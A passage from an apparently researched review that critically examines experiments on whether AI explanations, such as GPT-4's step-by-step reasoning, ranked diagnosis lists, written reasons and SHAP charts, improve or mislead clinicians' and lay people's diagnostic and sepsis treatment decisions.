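Radiologists who saw step-by-step explanations were 7.2 points more accurate (interval 0.3 to 14.2) than those who saw short answers. Spitzer and colleagues conclude that the reasoning helped radiologists notice and correct the model's errors, as the transparency account predicts. If they are right, this result is better evidence for that account than any of the heat map experiments.

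### Better explanations or better diagnoses?

Asking a language model to reason step by step can change its diagnosis as well as its explanation. GPT-4 diagnosed 16 of the 20 patients correctly when it reasoned step by step and 15 when it gave a short answer. The radiologists accepted roughly nine in ten of its correct diagnoses, so the extra correct diagnosis could have raised their accuracy by up to 4.5 points if they would otherwise have missed it. That would account for more than half of the 7.2-point advantage, and the remainder is well within the margin of error.

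Spitzer and colleagues checked in two ways whether differences in the model's accuracy explained the benefit of step-by-step explanations. In a regression that accounted for whether the model's diagnosis and explanation were correct, radiologists' odds of a correct diagnosis were still about 1.7 times as high with step-by-step explanations as with short answers. But step-by-step explanations no longer had a significant advantage when the analysis included only patients for whom the model's diagnosis and explanation were correct in every format or wrong in every format. For these patients, radiologists were right 94.0% of the time with step-by-step explanations, 95.8% with ranked lists, 89.6% with short answers and 77.6% without AI.

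This check doesn't prove that the original advantage came entirely from better diagnoses. The percentages are consistent with a subset of eight patients, and the radiologists diagnosed so many of them correctly that there was little room to improve. The model was probably right about nearly all of these patients too, so the check provides very little evidence about what happens when the model is wrong, which is when the reasoning was supposed to help.

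How often radiologists adopted the model's diagnosis is more informative. The next table uses the same measures as the earlier experiments. d′ measures how well people distinguish right advice from wrong, and a more negative c means a stronger tendency to accept advice. The table covers cases in which the diagnosis and explanation were both right or both wrong.

| Advice | Right diagnosis accepted | Wrong diagnosis accepted | d′ | c |
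|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short answer | 90.1% | 30.6% | 1.79 | −0.39 |
| Step-by-step explanation | 90.8% | 30.4% | 1.84 | −0.41 |
| Ranked list (first diagnosis) | 87.7% | 80.0% | 0.32 | −1.00 |

Radiologists accepted wrong diagnoses almost equally often with short answers and with step-by-step explanations. If the reasoning had helped them see the model's errors, they should have accepted fewer wrong diagnoses when they read it. These figures don't support the persuasion account either, because radiologists didn't accept wrong diagnoses more often with 189 words of argument than with a short answer. But the model made only five errors in its short answers and four in its step-by-step explanations, and these may have concerned different patients, so the experiment could easily have missed a modest effect in either direction.

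GPT-4 also sometimes gave a faulty explanation for a correct diagnosis. Radiologists who saw step-by-step explanations accepted 94.0% of these diagnoses, compared with 90.8% of correct diagnoses with sound explanations. If they were using the steps to check the answer, they should have accepted fewer diagnoses when the reasoning was faulty. They may instead have recognised the disease from the images and paid little attention to the steps.

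One of the cases shows how this could happen. A 59-year-old woman who had been blind in one eye for years developed pain and inflammation in it, and scans showed a mass there and many more in her liver. GPT-4 correctly concluded in its step-by-step answer that she had a melanoma of the eye that had spread. Under the heading "Pathological Confirmation", it counted the removal of her eye as evidence. But her surgeons had removed the eye partly to get tissue for a diagnosis, so the operation had not yet confirmed anything. A radiologist who agreed with GPT-4 would have reached the right diagnosis despite this flaw in its reasoning.

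The size of the advantage is uncertain for other reasons too. No radiologist in the AI groups diagnosed any cases alone first, so if the 23 who saw step-by-step explanations happened to be more skilled, their skill would be mistaken for an effect of the explanations. Spitzer and colleagues tried to adjust for experience, expertise and computer skills, and report an advantage of 7.0 points over short answers (interval −0.9 to 14.9). Their paper gives the same figures for a comparison with the control group, so one of the two results is probably an error. Adjusting for the length of the advice and the time radiologists spent reduced the advantage to 2.5 points. This is hard to interpret, because length is part of the difference between a step-by-step explanation and a short answer.

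### Why ranked lists misled radiologists

The largest difference in the experiment was between ranked lists and everything else. Radiologists accepted 80.0% of the wrong diagnoses at the top of the lists when the explanation was also wrong, and 63.3% when the explanation was right. A list from the model might have been expected to make them more careful, because doctors draw up lists of possible diagnoses to avoid settling on one too early.

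Spitzer and colleagues suggest that a list of five options looks complete, so doctors stop thinking of others. In the case of the woman with the eye tumour, GPT-4's list began with metastatic carcinoma and didn't include melanoma. The researchers also say the lists lacked explicit reasoning for each option, but this is less convincing, because the list in this case included arguments for or against all five.

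The model's errors may also have been more plausible in the ranked lists. The correct diagnosis was first for 13 patients and second for another three. In those three cases, a good radiologist might reasonably have chosen the wrong diagnosis at the top. Ranked lists and short answers were therefore wrong about partly different patients, and differences between those patients, rather than the format, could explain some of the gap in acceptance.

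Radiologists accepted slightly fewer correct diagnoses from ranked lists than from short answers. The researchers think that ranked lists might be appropriate for more accurate models, but these results give little reason to expect this. Although a more accurate model would reduce the harm from over-reliance on the lists, the results don't suggest a benefit that would outweigh the remaining harm.

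The radiologists rejected most of the model's errors when it gave a single diagnosis but accepted most of them when it gave a list of diagnoses. All the radiologists had completed specialist training, so expertise alone did not prevent these mistakes. On average, every group also did worse than the language model alone.

### Persuading lay people

Xu and colleagues separated the effect of the explanation from the accuracy of the diagnosis. GPT-4V only wrote reasons for another network's diagnoses, so people who saw written reasons didn't get more accurate advice than those who didn't.

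In the first of their two studies, 623 people without medical training read a short guide to melanoma, then decided whether photographs showed a melanoma or a harmless mole. Each person saw 12 photographs, and the AI classified ten of them correctly. The researchers randomly assigned people to see the AI's prediction with either the model's confidence, a Grad-CAM heat map, three similar images or written reasons.

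The researchers told GPT-4V to give its reasons in short bullet points, list only criteria it was certain of, and write nothing else. The reasons therefore left out doubts and evidence against the diagnosis. The researchers acknowledge that this prompt may have made the tone more confident, so other written explanations might persuade people less.

The final version of the paper appeared in *Nature Medicine* in August 2026. The main figures that DHInsights' *When AI explains itself, does it help or hurt clinical decision-making?* (2026) reports from it match those in the preprint, which gives the full comparison:

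| Display | Change in accuracy when the AI was right | Change when the AI was wrong | Change over all 12 images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction only | +8.6 points | −14.6 points | +4.8 points |
| Heat map | +9.5 points | −15.3 points | +5.5 points |
| Similar images | +10.9 points | −17.0 points | +6.3 points |
| Written reasons | +13.4 points | −21.1 points | +7.7 points |

The last column follows from the other two, because the AI was right about 10/12 of the images and wrong about 2/12. For written reasons,

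(10/12) × 13.4 − (2/12) × 21.1 = 11.2 − 3.5 = 7.7

and for the prediction alone, the same calculation gives 7.2 − 2.4, or about 4.7, which matches the reported figure apart from rounding.

The displays that helped lay people most when the AI was right also harmed them most when it was wrong, as the persuasion account predicts. Heat maps barely differed from the prediction alone, and overall gains did not differ significantly between displays. The evidence is better that written reasons caused extra harm when the AI was wrong, which the researchers estimated in a statistical model at 4.8 points (interval 0.3 to 9.3).

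Lay people also seemed to pay little attention to the quality of the reasons. When the AI was right, written reasons that dermatologists had rated poorly still raised accuracy 11.7 points more than poorly rated heat maps, and 9.2 points more than poorly rated sets of similar images. When the AI was wrong, people's confidence was a poorer guide to their accuracy if they had read written reasons. Heat maps and sets of similar images take some work to interpret, and Xu and colleagues think fluent explanations persuade people partly by sparing them that work.

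### When persuasion pays

Whether written reasons help lay people overall depends on how often the AI is right. Compared with the prediction alone, they add 13.4 − 8.6 = 4.8 points when the AI is right and cost 21.1 − 14.6 = 6.5 points when it is wrong. If p is the share of cases in which the AI is right, written reasons give more correct answers overall when

4.8p > 6.5(1 − p)

p > 6.5 / 11.3 ≈ 58%

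The AI in the experiment was right 83% of the time, well above this threshold. Across 1,000 photographs, written reasons would add about 40 correct answers when the AI was right and 11 errors when it was wrong.

An AI that is right less than 58% of the time shouldn't be advising lay people on this task anyway. On the same figures, the AI must be right in more than about 63% of cases for its prediction alone to improve their overall accuracy, and in more than about 61% for a prediction with written reasons to do so. So whenever the AI is accurate enough to help, written reasons would help more than the prediction alone. If all errors mattered equally, there would be no good reason to leave them out.

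But some errors do more harm than others. At 83% accuracy, written reasons do more harm than good if each extra error they cause is more than about 3.7 times as harmful as each error they prevent. A missed melanoma could easily be that much worse than an unnecessary visit to a doctor. Most of the improvement from AI came from lay people recognising harmless moles, so many of the errors they avoided were false alarms. If the AI's errors were often missed melanomas, the written reasons could do more harm than good while still raising overall accuracy.

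These thresholds also assume that a change in the AI's accuracy would not change how people respond to its right and wrong advice. That may not hold for long, because people who kept finding the AI wrong would probably stop trusting it. Lay people who use such software at home may not find out that it is wrong, at least until they see a doctor. *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* (2026), from the lead researcher's department, Columbia DBMI, raises the concern that patients will arrive already convinced of a wrong diagnosis and that doctors will have to talk them out of it.

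Some of the benefits came from the model instead of the explanations. The researchers had trained their network to perform similarly on light and dark skin, which reduced its bias without anyone having to spot that bias in an explanation. With the network's help, the difference in lay people's accuracy between skin tones fell from 3.3 points to 1.7. The researchers contrast this with earlier work by Matthew Groh and others, in which an AI that was right only 47% of the time widened the difference in physicians' accuracy.

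### Were the physicians resilient?

In their second study, Xu and colleagues gave 153 primary care physicians a much harder task. The physicians looked at photographs of skin diseases, without any patient history, and typed their three most likely diagnoses. Most of the images showed one of four conditions: atopic dermatitis, pityriasis rosea, Lyme disease or a lymphoma of the skin. The AI correctly diagnosed roughly 79% of the images.

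Physicians' first diagnosis was right 11.5% of the time without AI. Accuracy rose by 25.8 percentage points among those who saw only the prediction and by 17.7 points among those who also saw written reasons. The difference between these two groups was not significant, and its interval runs from 20.7 points in favour of the prediction alone to 4.4 points in favour of written reasons. MIT News reported that clinicians performed best with the prediction alone (Zewe, in *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*, 2026), which is true only of the averages. Fewer than 40 physicians saw each display, too few to determine whether written reasons slightly helped or substantially hindered them.

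When the AI was wrong, physicians' accuracy hardly changed with any of the displays. The researchers call the physicians resilient and suggest that they used the explanations to check a diagnosis they already had in mind, while lay people used them to form one.

But physicians were right only 11.5% of the time without AI, so they had very little accuracy to lose. Suppose a physician mistakes a Lyme disease rash for ringworm, then changes her answer to atopic dermatitis because the AI wrongly suggests it. She has followed bad advice, but her score stays at zero because her first answer was also wrong. If physicians' unaided accuracy was also about 11.5% on the images that the AI got wrong, always following its advice would have lowered their accuracy on those images by no more than about 11.5 points. Lay people, who were right about 70% of the time without AI, could lose much more.

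The researchers' measure of deference also mixes deference with lack of skill, because it classifies people as deferential if they were right only when the AI was right. If the AI is wrong about two images, a physician who ignores it completely and has an 11.5% chance of getting any image right has a 78% chance of missing both. She would probably count as deferential although she never took the AI's advice. For a lay person who is right 70% of the time, the chance of missing both is only 9%. This makes it hard to interpret the finding that deferential people were less accurate before they saw the AI's advice, since less accurate people are more likely to be classified as deferential.

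A better comparison is with the 320 medical students who did the same task as the physicians. The students relied on the AI more than the physicians did, both when it was right and when it was wrong, and written reasons misled them more easily. If students could be misled on these images, the difficulty of the task can't fully explain why physicians weren't, which gives some support to the claim that experience protects people. But the share of deferential people was only 6.7 percentage points higher among students, with an interval from 0.4 to 13.0. This figure also uses the same flawed measure.

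The physicians also made little use of good advice. The AI was right about nearly four in five images, but physicians who had its help listed the right diagnosis first in only about a third of cases. They included it among their three diagnoses in about 60% of cases, so many seem to have listed the AI's answer second or third. A physician who distrusts all advice will resist the AI's errors but also miss many diagnoses it gets right. To tell resilience from general distrust, the researchers would need to report how often physicians adopted the AI's diagnosis when it was wrong, as Spitzer and colleagues did.

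Written reasons seemed to help physicians know when they were right. The correlation between their confidence and accuracy was 0.494 with written reasons and 0.084 without AI, a significant difference. When the AI was wrong, confidence was also a better guide to accuracy with written reasons than with the other explanations. This could be useful in practice because a doctor who knows she is unsure can refer the patient to a dermatologist.

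A correlation between confidence and accuracy doesn't show that physicians are fully calibrated, though. If one physician is 80% confident and right 20% of the time, and another is 90% confident and right 30% of the time, confidence and accuracy rise together, but both physicians are badly overconfident. The reported correlation and its p-value also imply only about 26 data points. Physicians' average confidence rose by 3.5 points with written reasons but did not rise significantly with the prediction alone, even though accuracy rose more with the prediction alone.

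### Seeing the AI's advice first

Xu and colleagues also varied when people saw the advice. Half the participants made a diagnosis alone and then reconsidered it with the AI's help. The others saw the AI's advice from the start and then reconsidered their diagnosis after the advice disappeared from the screen.

By the second round, overall accuracy was about the same with either order, for both lay people and physicians. The share of deferential people was higher when the advice came first. Among lay people, the average rise was 8.4 points, which was not significant. Among physicians, the largest rise was 19.0 points, in those who read written reasons, and lead researcher Orson Xu describes the effect with written reasons as particularly strong in Columbia DBMI's account. The researchers see the higher deference as a sign of anchoring and recommend that clinicians commit to a diagnosis before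 they see the AI's.

The finding is plausible, but the evidence for it is weak. The 153 physicians were divided among eight combinations of display and order, about 19 in each, so a 19-point rise amounts to three or four people. The comparison of the two orders is also partly confounded, because one group made its final decision with the advice on the screen and the other made it from memory.

Spitzer and colleagues instead lean towards showing the advice early. They cite research on diagnostic software in which suggestions improved accuracy if doctors saw them before forming a hypothesis, but had little effect afterwards. Both recommendations rest on the fact that doctors make more use of advice they see early, which is good for patients when the advice is right and bad when it is wrong. Showing the advice late would therefore make most sense for a model that often fails or whose failures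 are especially dangerous, and showing it early would suit a model that is more accurate than its users.

Zewe describes a compromise in which the doctor gives her diagnosis first and the AI then suggests other conditions to consider. This would keep her judgement independent and still give her new ideas. But the AI would probably suggest a list of possible diagnoses, and radiologists handled such lists badly, so developers would need to test this approach before relying on it.

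### Changing the layout and disclosing limits

If prose persuades people by being easy to read, a different layout might make them think harder. *Optimal presentation of decision explanations* (Chu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested four layouts: a decision tree, a flowchart, a table, and text with the important evidence highlighted. In the experiment, 22 general practitioners used a simulated system that diagnosed lung disease through conversation. The researchers also varied how often the AI was wrong. Each doctor diagnosed 40 cases, five for every combination of layout and reliability.

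The layout had no significant effect on accuracy. Doctors were right 97.5% of the time with the more reliable AI and 95.5% with the less reliable one. Each combination of layout and AI therefore produced about four errors among all 22 doctors, too few to compare layouts. Every case also came with an explanation, so the experiment can't show whether explanations helped.

The doctors did so well partly because the task was easy in some respects. They studied each case for up to 90 seconds before seeing the AI's advice and then chose from three possible diagnoses. Their high accuracy with the less reliable AI fits the idea that thinking first protects people from bad advice, but Chu and colleagues didn't test showing the advice first.

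Of the layouts, doctors trusted highlighted text most and liked it best, although the researchers had expected them to find it the least credible. Decision trees took the least mental effort, and flowcharts took the longest to use. But highlighted text didn't make doctors measurably more accurate, so here too their preferences may be a poor guide to safety.

Another approach is to tell people about the model's weaknesses. In *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI*, Ventura, Katzke and colleagues (2026) gave 418 UK adults different introductions to a skin cancer model that showed a melanoma score, a reliability score and a heat map. Some of the introductions included examples of confident or uncertain predictions. One also showed that slightly rotating, blurring or brightening a photograph could greatly change the prediction. Only this introduction had a reliable effect on how closely people's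 trust in individual predictions matched the model's performance.

The effect was small compared with that of which 15 cases people happened to see. Their judgement didn't steadily improve as they saw more cases, probably because the researchers didn't tell them which predictions were right. Ventura and colleagues also asked for ratings rather than diagnoses, and didn't test written reasons. Their results suggest that showing people a concrete failure may work better than giving them general information about accuracy, but it is unclear whether this would stop anyone from accepting a fluent argument for a wrong diagnosis.

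### Results from early 2024 models

Both of the larger experiments used language models that are now more than two and a half years old and far less capable than current ones. Xu and colleagues used a March 2024 version of GPT-4V and collected their data between March and September of that year. Spitzer and colleagues ran their experiment in November and December 2025 but used a February 2024 version of GPT-4.

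Persuasive explanations would be more useful if the AI were more accurate. If it were right about 95% of the photographs, and lay people responded to right and wrong advice as they did in the experiment, written explanations would raise their accuracy by 11.7 percentage points, while the prediction alone would raise it by 7.4. A more accurate model would also leave doctors fewer errors to catch.

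Newer models may make far fewer errors than GPT-4, but the remaining errors would probably be harder to catch. Radiologists rejected about 70% of GPT-4's errors when it gave a single diagnosis, but some of those may have been obvious mistakes that a newer model wouldn't make. A newer model would mostly fail on difficult cases, where the radiologist is also unsure, and could write a better argument for the wrong answer. Radiologists might therefore reject a smaller share of its errors.

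## Risk scores and treatment advice, in simulation and in hospitals

In the experiments with scans and skin photographs, the researchers knew the diagnosis and could mark each answer right or wrong. Many clinical tools instead give a number, such as a 30% risk of deterioration, or recommend an action, such as a drug dose. A doctor can't check a 30% risk against a single patient, who either deteriorates or doesn't. If she acts on the warning and the patient stays well, the treatment may have worked or the warning may have been false. After she gives one dose of a drug, she can't observe how the patient would have done on a different dose.

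### Measuring how far advice moves a decision

When there is no correct answer to compare with, researchers can measure how far the advice moves a decision. The usual measure is the weight of advice, which Nicolson and colleagues also used for estimates of gestational age. It is how far a person moves from their first decision toward the advice, as a share of the distance between the two.

Suppose a doctor plans to give a patient 100 ml of fluid an hour, the AI recommends 300, and she settles on 200. She has moved halfway to the AI's recommendation, so the weight is 0.5.

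The weight doesn't show whether the patient is better off, because it is 0.5 whatever the best dose was. If the best dose was 250 ml, the doctor reduced her error from 150 ml to 50 ml. If it was 150 ml, she went from 50 ml too little to 50 ml too much and gained nothing. If it was 100 ml, she was right to begin with and the advice made her wrong.

The weight is also misleading when the doctor and the AI nearly agree. If she plans 290 ml, the AI recommends 300, and she then rereads the chart and chooses 270, the weight is −20/10 = −2, although she changed the dose by only 20 ml. If her plan already matches the advice, the denominator is zero and the weight can't be calculated.

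### Prescribing for sepsis with and without explanations

Much of the research on treatment advice concerns sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Doctors in intensive care support a septic patient's circulation with intravenous fluids and vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure. They disagree widely about the doses, and no trial has established the best doses for an individual patient.

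In *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making* (2023), Nagendran, Festor and colleagues asked 86 intensive care doctors to prescribe both drugs for patients described on a computer screen. The advice came from the AI Clinician, a model trained on the records of 17,083 patients with sepsis. It sorts patients into 750 groups with similar measurements, then recommends the doses associated with the best survival in each group.

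After four practice cases, each doctor prescribed for 12 patients. For some, the doctor saw only the patient's data. For others, the screen also showed a chart of the doses other doctors had given to similar patients, the AI's recommended doses, or those doses with an explanation. Different doctors saw the same patient under different conditions, and the researchers varied the order of the cases, which avoided the practice effects that complicated the melanoma studies.

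| Information added | Average change in fluid dose | Average change in vasopressor dose |
|---|---|---|
| Other doctors' doses | 70 ml/h | 0.04 mcg/kg/min |
| AI's doses | 90 ml/h | 0.05 mcg/kg/min |
| AI's doses with explanation | 85 ml/h | 0.05 mcg/kg/min |

The AI's advice changed prescriptions significantly, with or without an explanation, and adding the explanation had no visible further effect. The changes varied a lot around their averages, so the explanation may still have had a modest effect in either direction.

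These figures are absolute differences from the doses that other doctors chose without advice. They aren't weights of advice, because each doctor gave only one prescription per patient. A dose 50 ml higher and a dose 50 ml lower count the same, so the figures measure how far prescriptions moved but don't show on their own that every move was towards the AI.

The explanation was also a poor test of what explanations can do. It listed the five measurements on which the patient was closest to the average of the group the AI had put them in. A doctor could learn from this why the AI had chosen that group, but not why it recommended a particular dose for the group. Several participants said the listed measurements didn't seem physiologically plausible as reasons. On a scale from 1 to 5, doctors in training rated the explanations' usefulness at 2.22 on average and senior doctors at 1.97. These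 ratings didn't predict whose prescriptions were closer to the AI's when an explanation was shown, so asking doctors whether an explanation influenced them may not reveal whether it did.

Advice also made doctors' prescriptions differ more from one another when the recommended dose was higher than doctors usually chose, and less when it was lower. A hospital that buys such software to make treatment more consistent could therefore make it less consistent for some patients.

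### Accepting part of a recommendation

Doctors do much with treatment advice that a single number for influence leaves out. For *Ignore, Trust, or Negotiate*, Sivaraman, Bukowski and colleagues (2023) rebuilt the AI Clinician on newer records and asked 24 intensive care clinicians to think aloud while treating four patients. The researchers chose moments when the model's advice differed from what most doctors had done. Each clinician treated the first patient without AI, the second with a written recommendation, the third with a SHAP chart added, and the fourth with a chart comparing five possible treatments.

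For each drug, the clinicians chose whether to start or increase it, stop or reduce it, or leave it unchanged. They made the same choice as the AI for both drugs about 42% of the time, whichever display they saw. Without advice, they matched the AI 33% of the time. With 24 decisions per display, the difference is about two decisions.

Their opinions of the AI changed much more than their decisions did. They rated it 0.83 points more useful on a seven-point scale with the SHAP chart than with the recommendation alone, and said it increased their confidence more. Everyone saw the displays in the same order, so growing familiarity may partly explain this. The researchers had no correct treatment to compare the decisions with, and agreement with the AI hardly changed, but *Prescribing a dose of transparency* (Haas, Högemann and Thomas, 2026) cites the experiment as an example of explanations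 improving clinical performance and decision quality.

In the recordings, clinicians responded to the advice in four ways. Seven ignored it in every decision. Three either followed a recommendation completely or overruled it, mostly following it when they were unsure. Two accepted at least part of it every time. Twelve, the largest group, did what Sivaraman and colleagues call negotiating. They might give the fluid but not the vasopressor, accept the drug but change the dose, or agree with the plan but wait an hour or two to see how the patient responded.

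Negotiation may be sensible, but it produces treatments that nobody has evaluated. The model's survival estimates apply to the combinations of doses it recommends, so a doctor who combines half of a recommendation with half of her own plan might get the benefits of both or of neither. When clinicians saw the AI's advice, their agreement with the plan that most senior doctors chose unaided fell from 63% to 50%. But only six of the 36 decisions that departed from that plan fully matched the AI's recommendation.

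The SHAP chart had the same defect as the explanation Nagendran and colleagues used. It came from a separate model trained to predict which patients belonged to a group, and it showed which measurements put them there. One clinician wanted to know why low blood urea nitrogen, a marker related to kidney function and hydration, would be a reason to start fluids and not vasopressors. The chart didn't explain this, and the clinician went against the AI. Another had assumed the recommendation was based on the pressure in a large vein near the heart, and put extra effort into guessing where it had come from. Clinicians rated the cases as harder when the AI gave them more information. That could reflect useful extra thought or time wasted on a chart that didn't address their question.

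Some of the best reasons for rejecting the advice had nothing to do with the explanation. One clinician said of a recommended 75 ml of fluid over four hours, "To me that's like sprinkling water on her." Eleven clinicians wanted information the model didn't have, for example from raising the patient's legs to see whether her circulation responded to more fluid. A doctor can do this test at the bedside in minutes, and the result is more relevant to the dose than a list of the model's inputs.

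### Adding a clinical note

*Comparison of SHAP and clinician friendly explanations reveals effects on clinical decision* (2025) found that the right kind of explanation does affect treatment decisions, although the earlier sepsis studies might suggest that explanations make no difference. The experiment tested three displays: the AI's result alone, the result with a SHAP plot, and the result with both a SHAP plot and a clinical explanation in words. Clinicians saw the displays in a counterbalanced order, so practice did not always favour the same one. They accepted the advice most when it came with both the plot and the clinical explanation. Usability scores, out of 100, were about 60 for the result alone, 69 with the plot, and 73 with both.

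This fits what the sepsis clinicians said they were missing. A plot of numbers leaves the doctor to work out how each input relates to the treatment, while a written note can explain the connection. This also fits the dermatology results, where written reasons swayed lay people more than pictures did, towards both right and wrong answers.

In the experiment with the clinical note, trust, satisfaction and usability all correlated with acceptance of the advice. This would be expected whether the note informed clinicians or merely persuaded them. Only clinicians' response to bad advice could distinguish the two.

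### When the advice is wrong

Jacobs, Pradier and colleagues (2021) included bad advice in their study, *How machine-learning recommendations influence clinician treatment selections*. They asked 220 US clinicians, mostly psychiatrists, to choose antidepressants for patients described in writing. Five experts in psychiatric drugs had rated 24 antidepressants for each patient, giving 1 to the best choices, 0.5 to fair ones and 0 to poor ones. The researchers could measure decisions against these ratings, although the ratings were a panel's opinion, not a record of which patients recovered.

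Each clinician made five choices without advice and 12 with it. The researchers wrote the advice themselves and made a third of the top recommendations wrong. They used four kinds of display. For one, a "placebo" explanation, they wrote only that the recommendation was based on the patient's diagnostic codes. The feature-based explanation listed four facts from the patient's history that had supposedly contributed to the recommendation. The rule-based one gave prescribing principles, such as favouring sedating drugs for a patient with insomnia.

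| Explanation | Average score with right advice | Average score with wrong advice |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.394 | 0.298 |
| Placebo | 0.357 | 0.311 |
| Features | 0.397 | 0.262 |
| Prescribing rules | 0.390 | 0.327 |

Clinicians scored 0.357 without advice and averaged 0.356 with it, because the losses from wrong advice cancelled out the small gains from right advice. They would have scored 0.667 by always taking the top recommendation.

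The lowest score in the table, 0.262, is the only one significantly below the score without advice. Critics of XAI can cite it, but it reflects both the wrong advice and its explanation. The wrong advice alone had already lowered the score to 0.298. The features may have lowered it by another 0.036, but that further drop was not significant. The loss was smallest with prescribing rules, which would make sense if doctors could check the rules against the patient, but this difference wasn't significant either.

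One result raises some doubt about the data. Clinicians who called themselves extremely familiar with machine learning, about a fifth of the sample, chose the recommended drug only 5% of the time, close to the roughly 4% expected from picking at random among 24 drugs. These clinicians may have distrusted the advice on principle, but Jacobs and colleagues recruited through social media over two days and paid with gift cards, so some participants may have answered carelessly.

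*Assessing the communication gap between AI models and healthcare professionals* (Wysocki, Davies and colleagues, 2023) tested CORONET, a tool that hospitals could already use online. It scores cancer patients with COVID-19 from 0 to 3 and recommends hospital admission for scores above 1. Twenty-three health professionals judged five invented patients using the score alone, then five others using the score, a SHAP chart, and a plot of earlier patients' scores and outcomes.

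The researchers included one patient in each set whom the tool wrongly advised sending home. With the score alone, 15 of the 23 professionals (65%) followed the wrong advice, compared with 11 (48%) with the explanation. This drop may not support the transparency account, because the two patients had different illnesses and everyone saw them in the same order. A difference of four people could easily have arisen because the second patient's danger was easier to see.

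A feature attribution couldn't show the cause of either error. CORONET assesses only the severity of COVID-19, but these patients needed admission because of complications or risks from recent chemotherapy. A SHAP chart shows only the factors included in the model, so a doctor would have to think of chemotherapy herself to notice that it was missing. A sentence on the screen saying that the tool doesn't assess cancer emergencies would probably have been more useful than either chart.

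The timings suggest that explanations affected how quickly people worked. Professionals who agreed with the tool took a median of 38 seconds with the explanation and 48 seconds without it. Those who disagreed took 84 seconds with it and 61 without, although this difference was not significant. Wysocki and colleagues read this pattern as a sign of confirmation bias, with explanations reassuring people who already agreed and prompting more thought in those who didn't. But the explained cases came later, so people who agreed may just have become faster with practice. Nine participants were clearly in a hurry, finishing the whole questionnaire in under 15 minutes and spending less than six of those on all ten patients.

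### A simulated intensive care ward

People may answer a questionnaire less carefully than they would treat a patient. High-fidelity simulation, which hospitals already use for training, reproduces more of the real setting. In *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care* (Festor, Nagendran and colleagues, 2025), 38 physicians worked in a mock intensive care room with a patient mannequin, a working monitor, a paper chart and a nurse played by a researcher. Each physician assessed six patients with sepsis, prescribed fluid and a vasopressor, saw an AI's recommendation, and prescribed again.

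Four recommendations were safe and two were unsafe, meaning extreme overdoses or underdoses. In one unsafe case, the AI recommended a dramatic increase in vasopressor for a patient whose blood pressure was already high. The physicians then said whether they would stop each recommendation if a machine were about to carry it out. They stopped 83% of the unsafe recommendations and 29% of the safe ones.

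The measures used for the earlier experiments give a d′ of 1.51 and a c of 0.20 here. The physicians were good at separating safe advice from unsafe, and the positive c means they leaned slightly towards refusing advice, whereas the dermatologists and radiologists leaned towards accepting it. Neither figure is directly comparable with those from the diagnostic studies, because the errors here were meant to look wrong to most specialists. Festor and colleagues acknowledge that, because they used extreme doses, their results may overstate how often doctors would stop bad advice.

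The paper's abstract gives a higher figure for unsafe advice, with 92% of clinicians rejecting it, compared with 29% for safe advice. The 92% includes physicians who didn't stop the advice but asked for a senior colleague's opinion, while the 29% leaves such physicians out. Physicians also asked for help after 36% of safe recommendations, so it is fairer to compare 83% for unsafe advice with 29% for safe advice.

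Physicians who refused a recommendation could still be influenced by it. The weight of advice did not differ significantly between safe and unsafe recommendations, although physicians stopped the unsafe ones nearly three times as often. Vasopressor doses changed more after unsafe advice, by an average of 0.08 mcg/kg/min compared with 0.01 after safe advice.

A companion paper, Nagendran, Festor and colleagues (2024), in *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour with safe and unsafe explainable AI*, helps to explain this. It covers the 19 physicians whose eye movements the researchers could record. Their final vasopressor doses were on average 0.04 away from the safe recommendations and 0.30 away from the unsafe ones. If physicians generally moved towards the advice, the weights were roughly

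safe: 0.01 / (0.01 + 0.04) = 0.20

unsafe: 0.08 / (0.08 + 0.30) ≈ 0.21

This estimate is rough because it combines averages from 38 physicians with averages from half of them. It suggests that physicians moved about a fifth of the way towards the AI's dose in both cases, which is a large change when that dose is extreme. A doctor could reject an absurd recommendation and still prescribe a worse dose than she first planned, as anchoring would predict. There was some protection, because the physicians most influenced by unsafe advice tended to be the ones who asked for help.

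Each AI recommendation came with four explanations: a comparison with other possible doses, a predicted change in mortality, the five most important inputs, and three influential past cases. Physicians looked at the AI screen more when the advice was unsafe, with 962 fixations (pauses of the eye) compared with 704 when it was safe. Nearly all of the additional fixations were on the recommendation itself. The average number of fixations on the explanations rose from 75 to 94, which was not statistically significant.

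Nagendran and colleagues conclude that the explanations didn't appear to rescue physicians from bad advice. That conclusion is slightly stronger than the eye-tracking data support. The count rose by a quarter, from 75 to 94, and the researchers say 19 people were too few to detect a difference of this kind. Physicians also don't necessarily use what they look at. Relative to size on the screen, they looked most at the past cases, yet they rated them the least useful of the four explanations.

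Every trial included the explanations, so the experiment can't show what physicians would have done without them. The researchers also invented the advice and the explanations without using a model, so the explanations couldn't expose a fault in a model's reasoning, as supporters of XAI hope they will. Physicians who recognised the unsafe doses probably did so from their own knowledge of sepsis. They didn't look back at the chart or monitor any more after unsafe advice than after safe advice.

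The simulation captured pressure from colleagues, which questionnaires leave out. In one of the unsafe cases, the nurse tried up to three times to change the physician's mind about stopping the AI. Two physicians, both junior, gave in and let an unsafe recommendation through.

### What happens in live care

Research on real patients is much scarcer. *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine* (Jackson, Brown and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 45 studies with at least 30 clinicians each, only two of which took place in real clinical settings. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare* (Strong, Rogers and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 140 studies, 26 of them on treatment decisions. Only four of those 26 measured what happened to patients in real care, including a randomised trial of decision support for asthma and a study of a hospital's sepsis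 alerts.

Results from hospitals have been mixed. Sivaraman and colleagues report that clinicians came to accept two sepsis warning systems, Sepsis Watch and TREWS, in hospitals that installed them. They suggest clinicians did so partly because the systems helped staff coordinate care, and partly because doubters could easily ignore them. But they also say such warnings have generally not changed treatment or outcomes. Jackson and colleagues describe deployments in which clinicians rejected advice that conflicted with their own judgement, so patients did no better. Festor and colleagues mention an alert for sudden kidney injury that performed well on past records but made outcomes worse in use.

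None of this establishes whether explanations help. According to Strong and colleagues, the four studies of patient outcomes measured how a whole tool or procedure affected outcomes such as asthma attacks, deaths from sepsis, or time in surgery. None compared the same tool with and without its explanations. The experiments that did vary the explanation used written cases or old records, so nobody's treatment depended on the answers.

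A trial of an explained tool against usual care can't fill this gap, however large it is. Suppose 20% of patients with sepsis die under usual care and 17% die when doctors receive an alert that lists the contributing factors. The total benefit is three percentage points, and it is the sum of two effects:

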